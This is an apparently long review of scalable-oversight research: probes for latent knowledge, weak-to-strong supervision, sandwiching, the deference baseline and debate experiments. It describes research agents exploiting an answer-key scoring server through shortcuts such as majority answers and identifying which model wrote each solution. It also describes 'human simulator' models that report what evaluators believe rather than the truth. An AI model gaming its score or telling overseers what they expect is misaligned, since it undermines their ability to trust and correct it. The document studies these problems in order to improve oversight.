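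In a recent Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to recover the performance gap between two small open models at judging chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so the failure may not be fundamental.

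### Telling what a model knows from what a person would believe

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when its supervisors can't check. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that parliament cut the deposit time limit to two years, and that most people, including its evaluators, still believe it is six. The model could learn to report the law, or it could learn to predict what the evaluators would believe. The two strategies give the same answers except where the evaluators are wrong, and in those cases predicting their beliefs earns more reward. Researchers sometimes call a model that does this a human simulator.

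One approach is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, instead of what it writes. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. Fitting a probe is easy with a set of statements known to be true or false, but researchers without such a set have to use some property of truth instead.

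Burns had proposed a way to do this with other colleagues in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each statement into a pair, such as "Is the time limit six years? Yes" and "Is the time limit six years? No". After removing the average difference between "yes" and "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word, it looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ with a low value of

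> (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is low when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is low when the probe assigns at least one of the two statements a probability near zero. For example, the second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Other properties besides truth have this structure. "What most people believe" and "what a conservative would say" also give opposite, confident answers to the two versions. The formula can't distinguish these properties from truth, so the probe may pick up whichever property stands out most in the activations.

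Other methods look for a set of labels that fit together instead of a direction. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this general kind, in which it includes debate, have matched training on correct labels. Its explanation is that a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about the world, so labels that fit together well according to the model are often right. By the same reasoning, an error the model learned in pretraining would fit in just as well.

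These methods also depend on the model recognising which property the developer wants. In a deliberately impossible test in the 2025 paper, a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to choose the better poem, and the method failed. The paper also shows that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. On a task where models far exceed people, five human annotators produced perfectly consistent labels that were only 60% accurate.

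*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and related methods under less favourable conditions than earlier studies. It compared methods that need no labels with probes trained on easy labelled examples, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probes would also work on harder questions.

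In one set of tests, researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and gave one solution in each pair a noticeable feature other than truth, such as added exclamation marks or a statement that a character agreed with it. Accuracy fell most when the model represented the added feature most strongly. The test closest to ordinary factual claims used political statements from a fact-checking website. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were correct.

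The second difficulty was an unbalanced training set. Contrast-consistent search was designed for sets with roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, but a developer checking a good model's answers might have 95 true ones for every five false, and wouldn't know the proportion. The third was questions with no definite answer. A good method should be confident about a mathematics solution and unsure about a political value judgement, so the researchers mixed both kinds of question. No method did reliably well on any of the three difficulties. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

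Probes could catch errors that behavioural methods miss. If a model represents the two-year limit internally but writes "six" because evaluators prefer it, all ten of its answers might agree and stay consistent under cross-examination. A probe might still detect the two-year limit in the model's activations. On current evidence, though, a developer couldn't assume that a probe had detected what the law says rather than what people commonly believe it says.

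### Testing a signal without an answer key

All four kinds of signal are meant to work without correct answers, but researchers needed correct answers to show that the signals worked. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy against reference answers. Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires a model trained on correct labels. Even a finished probe may need outside information, because the formula for contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better score.

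Anthropic's agents also depended on an answer key because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right. On the programming problems, it worked out which model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. Both shortcuts could raise the score without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge, so the researchers ran the main search on chat replies. Without an answer key, a developer could not run such a search or easily notice the shortcuts.

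A signal can be tested on questions that experts can answer and then used on questions they can't, but its performance may not carry over. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor this way, using a small set of tasks with known answers. However, their own results varied so much by subject that a test on biology questions would misrepresent how well the method works on general knowledge.

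The mix of errors can also change as questions get harder. Suppose a consistency check catches 80% of arbitrary errors and none of the steady ones. If a fifth of the errors on the test questions are steady, the check catches 64% of all errors, but this falls to 32% if three-fifths are steady on the harder questions. For the same number of errors, the developer would see fewer warnings and might conclude that the model was making fewer mistakes.

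Agreement between different signals would be more reassuring only if they didn't fail for the same reason. A model trained on outdated pages could repeat the six-year limit in every sample, give the same answer when questioned, and represent it internally as true. Other models could also give that answer.

For some questions, a developer could test a signal by waiting for the answer. A model could predict the result of a drug trial before publication, or how a court will decide a pending case, and the developer could later check whether the signal had separated the right predictions from the wrong ones. Nobody would have to know the answer in advance. But waiting takes time, and this method tests predictions, which may go wrong for different reasons than statements about existing law. It also can't help with questions that no later event will settle.

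## Do assisted non-experts do better than simply trusting the model?

The deference baseline is the accuracy an evaluator would reach by always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, the baseline is 75%. Sources, critiques and fact-checking tools take time and money, so they should help a non-expert beat that baseline. Many experiments only compare people who have AI help with people who have none. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this is an easy test when the AI is more accurate than the people, because people can pass it by always following the AI's advice.

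### How many errors an evaluator has to catch

Suppose a model answers questions that have two possible answers, and is right with probability *a*. An evaluator keeps a share *r* of its right answers and overturns a share *w* of its wrong ones. With only two choices, overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the evaluator's accuracy is

> *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *a*. The evaluator therefore beats deference only if the wrong answers they overturn, (1 − *a*)*w*, outnumber the right answers they throw away, *a*(1 − *r*). That means

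> *w* > *a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*)

| Model's accuracy | Share of errors to overturn, if the evaluator keeps 90% of right answers | The same, if they keep 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 3% |
| 75% | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 95% | No share is enough | 38% |

If a model is right 95% of the time, an evaluator who rejects a tenth of its right answers loses 9.5 of them per 100 questions and has only five errors to correct. As models improve, an evaluator who rejects the same share of right answers must correct a larger share of the wrong ones to do better than trusting the model. That share can be high for a weak model too. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. People who read passages kept 79% of its right verdicts, so they had to overturn about 74% of the wrong ones to beat it, but they overturned only 54%.

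An evaluator who is less accurate than the model can still be useful. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the evaluator keeps 90% of its right answers and overturns half of its wrong ones. The evaluator is then right only 88% of the time. But about 21% of the answers they reject are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so an expert could save time by checking the rejected ones first. The evaluator's verdicts could also be useful for training, since they approve right answers more often than wrong ones. The comparison with simply trusting the model matters most when the evaluator's verdict is final.

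### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching with two sets of four-option questions. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, though reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. They could ask an Anthropic chatbot anything and restart the conversation whenever they suspected the chatbot had made something up.

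| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assisted people beat the model's best score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. They described strategies that sound like real oversight. Some asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the whole question, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them early on. Others asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation and looked for inconsistencies.

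The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each task who had scored far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions). They had a reason to do this, because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but the exclusions made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

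Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which someone evaluating uncertain answers would not. This seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the assisted questions to the second. They were still too trusting at times. On the exam questions where the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

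### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler explanation for the gain on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone noticing a flaw in the model's reasoning.

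A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. If participants knew some answers for certain and guessed blindly on the rest, their unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew about 43% of the answers (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57). If they kept those and accepted the model's answer to everything else, they would score

> 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is almost exactly what they scored with the model. The close match is partly luck. People's knowledge isn't all or nothing, the two conditions used different questions, and the model was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know. But the calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain.

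Recchia and colleagues' own evidence comes from the transcripts. Participants who got an exam question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. The gap was wider in a repeat with a stronger model, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. But people probably also ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simpler strategy may explain some of the improvement.

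The story questions showed no such pattern, and nobody could have known those answers beforehand. Participants used the model to find quotations or distinctive words, then looked them up in the story. This seems a better example of non-experts checking a model, but they needed a source that settled the question.

The strategy for exam questions stops working when the evaluator has no knowledge that the model lacks. A housing lawyer might still correct a chatbot's answer about lodgers, but a non-expert would have nothing to add.

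### Questioning a model about law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban that participants were unlikely to know anything about. Each question had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5 without access to the web. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and arranged for it to be right on three of each person's four. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and recommended the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

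Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answers would have given 75%. By the paper's counts, participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. The 71% overall accuracy implies that they kept about 82% of the right answers and lost roughly 100 (counting any on which they ended up undecided). To offset those losses and match the model's 75%, they would have had to correct about 54% of the wrong answers.

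Not all of the 72 corrections came from skilful questioning. In 20 cases, the model argued for the right answer this time, and in six the participant had learned nothing useful. Forty participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions. That might be harder with a newer model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

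Before questioning the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. Their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%, while the other participants' accuracy was 69%, significantly below the model's. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more often right than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The setup was also not a full debate, in which each side could have replied to the other.

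Participants who saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because the other participants put more trust in the model, which was usually right. The chance of a £6 bonus for useful questioning strategies did not significantly affect accuracy.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer, such as what exactly a Lojban word means.

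| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% | |
| Web research with GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with suggested research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research alone (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer. The suggested questions didn't help, since participants who received them trusted GPT-4's right answers slightly less and its wrong answers just as much. The peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), offers a possible reason. Experts judged that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

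The ten people who researched without AI help were not part of the randomised comparison and were too few for a precise estimate. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of the others, while two scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered much more closely around its accuracy, as one would expect if they mostly deferred to it. Seeing the answer may therefore help weak researchers but make strong ones less accurate.

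The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each right answer, but they also scored about 75%.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, a person who reads in an AI answer that a deposit claim has a six-year limit and moves on may be showing automation bias. If they instead search for "six-year limit deposit claim", find several old pages and ignore the one that gives two years, they are showing confirmation bias. Searching can then leave them more certain of the wrong answer.

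In the second study, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after they did their research, even when the answers were wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding nothing against an answer is a legitimate reason to trust it a little more. Suppose an evaluator starts out 75% confident in each answer, and that research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If nothing turns up, confidence should rise to 81%:

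> 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81

But average confidence in the *wrong* answers should still fall. It rises to 81% for the 70% of errors that go undetected and drops to zero for the rest, so the average is 57%. This average should fall for any evaluator who weighs the evidence correctly. The rise that Recchia and colleagues measured therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to what they found, or to finding nothing.

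Confirmation bias is one plausible reason. Another is that the web pages were misleading, possibly the same ones GPT-4 learned its mistakes from. If so, they might also have misled someone who had never seen its answer. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't randomly assign anyone to research the questions without seeing the answer.

People can also reject advice they should have taken. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI advisers. When both advisers gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the advisers disagreed and one was right, they switched only 45% of the time. Teams seem to have relied on superficial features of the explanations, such as whether they contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right. An evaluator who doubts answers for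 the wrong reasons will reject right ones, and this does more harm as models improve.

### Results from 106 experiments

Disappointing results also occur with other kinds of AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text. They reported differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

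| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the stronger of the two working alone did better still. The last two rows matter most for oversight, because a non-expert judging a capable model is usually the weaker of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

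AI explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions between fixed options. Results were better for creating content, though the average gain was not statistically significant. Factual checking is mostly a decision task. However, the experiments used very different tasks and people, and most predate current chatbots, so the averages can't predict how well a particular method of oversight would work.

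Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants learned whether they had been right. When people received both AI explanations and feedback on their answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = +0.30), although the uncertainty range included no effect. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

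None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. If feedback does help, a developer could train evaluators on questions with known answers and then give them questions whose answers are uncertain, though the skill might not carry over.

### Giving people the right cases

Some experiments have beaten the deference baseline. Jain and colleagues did so by letting people decide only the sentences on which their fact-checking model was least confident. The model was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, which made deference easier to beat. In a later round, people working alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the model had judged correctly. By the formula, they had to be right on about 44% of the sentences it had misjudged to beat deference, and they were right on 61.5%.

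This is good evidence that non-experts can add to a stronger model's accuracy on a factual task with a realistic set of answers. But the method works only as long as people are better than the model on some group of cases.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that this advantage can easily disappear. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers on a set of cases where it was wrong more often than right. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern. Dividing the question this way might help with the lodger's deposit. One person could look up the current time limit without knowing what the chatbot had written, though somebody would still have to think to ask whether the lodger was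 a tenant.

A second contrary result comes from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond. They did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement when they worked alone, but better than it on most requirements when they had its help. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

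This is harder to reconcile with Recchia and colleagues' findings, because the AI was better at the task than the people were, and they could see its recommendations. The difference may be due to the tasks. Reviewing a requirement probably means comparing a recommendation with documents in a case, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants compared the chatbot's claims with a story. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find the relevant law or medicine first and then understand it. If that explanation is right, assisted non-experts should do best when they are given the evidence and need little training to understand it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports part of this. People checking AI answers against a document were faster with selected passages than with the full text, and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the AI when they were given its explanations instead.

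### What a decisive experiment would need

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. They caution that their own null results apply only to the simple methods they tried. A better test would use factual questions that non-experts answer little better than chance, with answers that several experts had confirmed. It would randomly assign people to at least four groups:

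- People who read the model's answer and do nothing else
- People who research the question without seeing the answer
- People who see the answer and then research it
- People who see the answer and use the method under test

Comparing the second and third groups would show how much harm comes from seeing the answer first. The researchers should repeat the experiment with models of different accuracy, reporting *r* and *w* separately for each, to show whether the method still beats simply trusting the model as models become more accurate. They could test Berger and colleagues' explanation by having some participants practise beforehand on questions with feedback. If people judge only selected cases, the researchers should choose the confidence threshold using a different set of questions.

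The main difficulty is that the study needs many questions. If a model is right 95% of the time, a set of 48 questions contains only two or three errors. To measure the share of errors people overturn to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 100 different errors, and therefore about 2,000 questions for each model. They could save money by including a higher proportion of wrong answers, but participants might notice and become more suspicious than they would be in practice. Giving each person a different random selection from a large pool of questions would avoid that problem, but experts would first have to check all 2,000 answers.

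## When does debate lead a non-expert judge to the truth?

Debate would be worth the effort if it helped non-experts in cases where searching the web or questioning a single model did not. Experiments since 2022 have produced conflicting results on whether it does. The experiments differ in who judged, what the judge could see, and what the researchers compared debate with, which explains much of the conflict.

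### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories also used in the first sandwiching experiment. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The story is hidden evidence, which the debaters can read but the judge cannot. It stands in for an expert's knowledge, with the advantage that the researchers know the right answers.

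In the first experiments, debate did not help human judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions about stories. Parrish and colleagues reported this in two 2022 papers, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In both, people wrote the arguments and the judges did not have full access to the stories.

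In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited practised debaters and let the judge decide when to end each debate. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies in which human consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

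Judges were right after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the study, when the group of debaters had changed somewhat. They also scored each judge on the probability *p* that the judge finally gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each of the *t* times the judge chose to continue:

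> score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops scores −1. The average judge did better than that in debates (−0.89) but worse in consultancies (−1.24). Long sessions partly explain the consultancy score, but confident mistakes also lower scores sharply, since a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It also argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. By comparison, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled their judges in 40% of sessions.

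Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, and software again verified the quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The 21 human judges had practiced for several weeks and passed a selection process, so they were probably better than typical raters.

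Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The debaters' skill mattered more. When Khan and colleagues made model debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the arguments for right answers improved more than the arguments for wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate.

### Missing text or bad reasoning

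These gains show that a judge can learn facts from two rival experts, but not that debate exposes bad reasoning. A judge who hasn't read a story mainly lacks its text, which a debater can supply by quoting the right sentence. In the answer about the lodger's deposit, a debater could expose the outdated time limit by quoting the current statute. The answer also wrongly applies a tenants' law to a lodger, and quotation would not expose that error, because a judge could read the whole statute and still not understand why section 12 doesn't apply.

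A judge's accuracy seems to depend on which parts of the story they see, not only on how much. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

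Debate's advantage is in finding evidence. Khan and colleagues found that their judges' mistakes in debates were most often caused by a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. They also warn that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

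The comparison with assigned consultancy also makes debate look better than it might in practice. From Michael and colleagues' figures, judges were right about 88% of the time when a human consultant argued for the truth and 60% of the time otherwise. If consultants chose their own answers and were right a share *p* of the time, judges' accuracy would be

> 0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*)

which exceeds debate's 84% once *p* is above about 86%. In the original QuALITY study, annotators who could read the stories got 89% of the hard questions right. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model with the story in front of it was right 92.5% of the time, so accepting its answer would have beaten the human judges as well as the model ones.

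The experiments therefore test whether a judge can find the truth when an expert may be lying. That may well be the more important problem for safety, but the results are not evidence that debate works better than asking a good model and believing its answer.

### When the judge can see everything

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. In mathematics, programming and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters could. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks than on those where only the debaters could read the story, and some were zero.

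In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues had a critic help a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. Their findings help explain when such gains appear. The researchers also read samples of the verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself. The results for each pair of models follow, with accuracy measured by macro-F1 and the judge's own checks counted only among correct verdicts.

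| Stronger and weaker model | Task | Gain from debate over open consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
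| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. The judge kept checking in the same pairings in which the critic was more accurate than the unaided judge, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's checking or the critic's accuracy matters more.

Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved. That share fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant that argued independently for its own solution did not have this effect, so the benefit didn't come merely from more text or computing.

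In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. A single critique may be enough because the critic has read the solution before replying to it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time, so a judge who stopped after one round had not seen either side reply to the other. Judges stopped that early in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. Parrish and colleagues' shortest debates may have failed for the same reason.

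In the successful pairings, the judge may have added little. Judges who saw the critic ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy, so a developer could have adopted the critic's verdicts and saved the cost of a judge. A judge becomes necessary when the critic might be lying, but the experiment didn't test that because the critics were free to state their own view.

### Judges who already have an opinion

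Readers of an unfamiliar story have no opinion about it, but evaluators often have opinions about medicine or politics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of vaccines or masks. The participants judged claims such as whether cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite reliable and unreliable web pages. The judges read its arguments but could not open the pages.

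Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 56% after consultancy. These judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

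However, the comparison is flawed because everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people had also had more practice by then. Their initial accuracy suggests they knew only slightly more at the start, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

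The consultants again argued for the wrong answer about half of the time. According to the paper's combined figures, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If a consultant chose its own side and was right more than about 70% of the time, the same judges would therefore have done better with it than with debate.

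### Ten topics and 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger set of experiments, with 507 human judgements. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

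The main result comes from 92 of these people. The number who changed their minds in each direction can be calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

Debate moved people towards the truth more often than away from it, while consultants moved them about equally often in both directions, as one might expect when half of the consultants are arguing for a falsehood. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

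The headline gain of 16 points (*p* = 0.028) probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so more than half of the gain only brought it up to the level of guessing. The difference between the two final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also have arisen by chance in groups of this size.

Other groups in the same study strengthen the case. Another 232 people read a debate and judged it alone before a discussion. Across these people and the 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. This ten-point gain is smaller than the 16 points among the 92 alone, but it is based on three times as many people.

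Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before reading it. The 58.4% score was not significantly above chance, so it does not establish that they learned something about the topic in general.

### Votes, discussions and model judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident voters, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The two methods differed by only two groups after the debate, which is weak evidence for weighting votes by confidence.

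The result after the debate is about what simple probability predicts. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

> 3(0.59)² − 2(0.59)³ ≈ 0.63

so a vote adds about four points. It would add less if judges shared the same misconception. Talking added nothing measurable. People who discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

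Results were mixed for model judges. These are the scores of six models that answered, read a debate and answered again, with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

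Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told each model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if given good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

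Panels of model judges didn't solve the problem. Having copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote did not significantly improve accuracy, even with seven copies, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given them different personalities, so the variety of models may not be the reason.

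Carro and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their questions don't require long chains of reasoning and are hard because the content is unfamiliar. Some of the model judges were not much weaker than the debaters. The debaters argued for fixed statements, whereas a model trying to deceive could choose whichever falsehood was easiest to defend.

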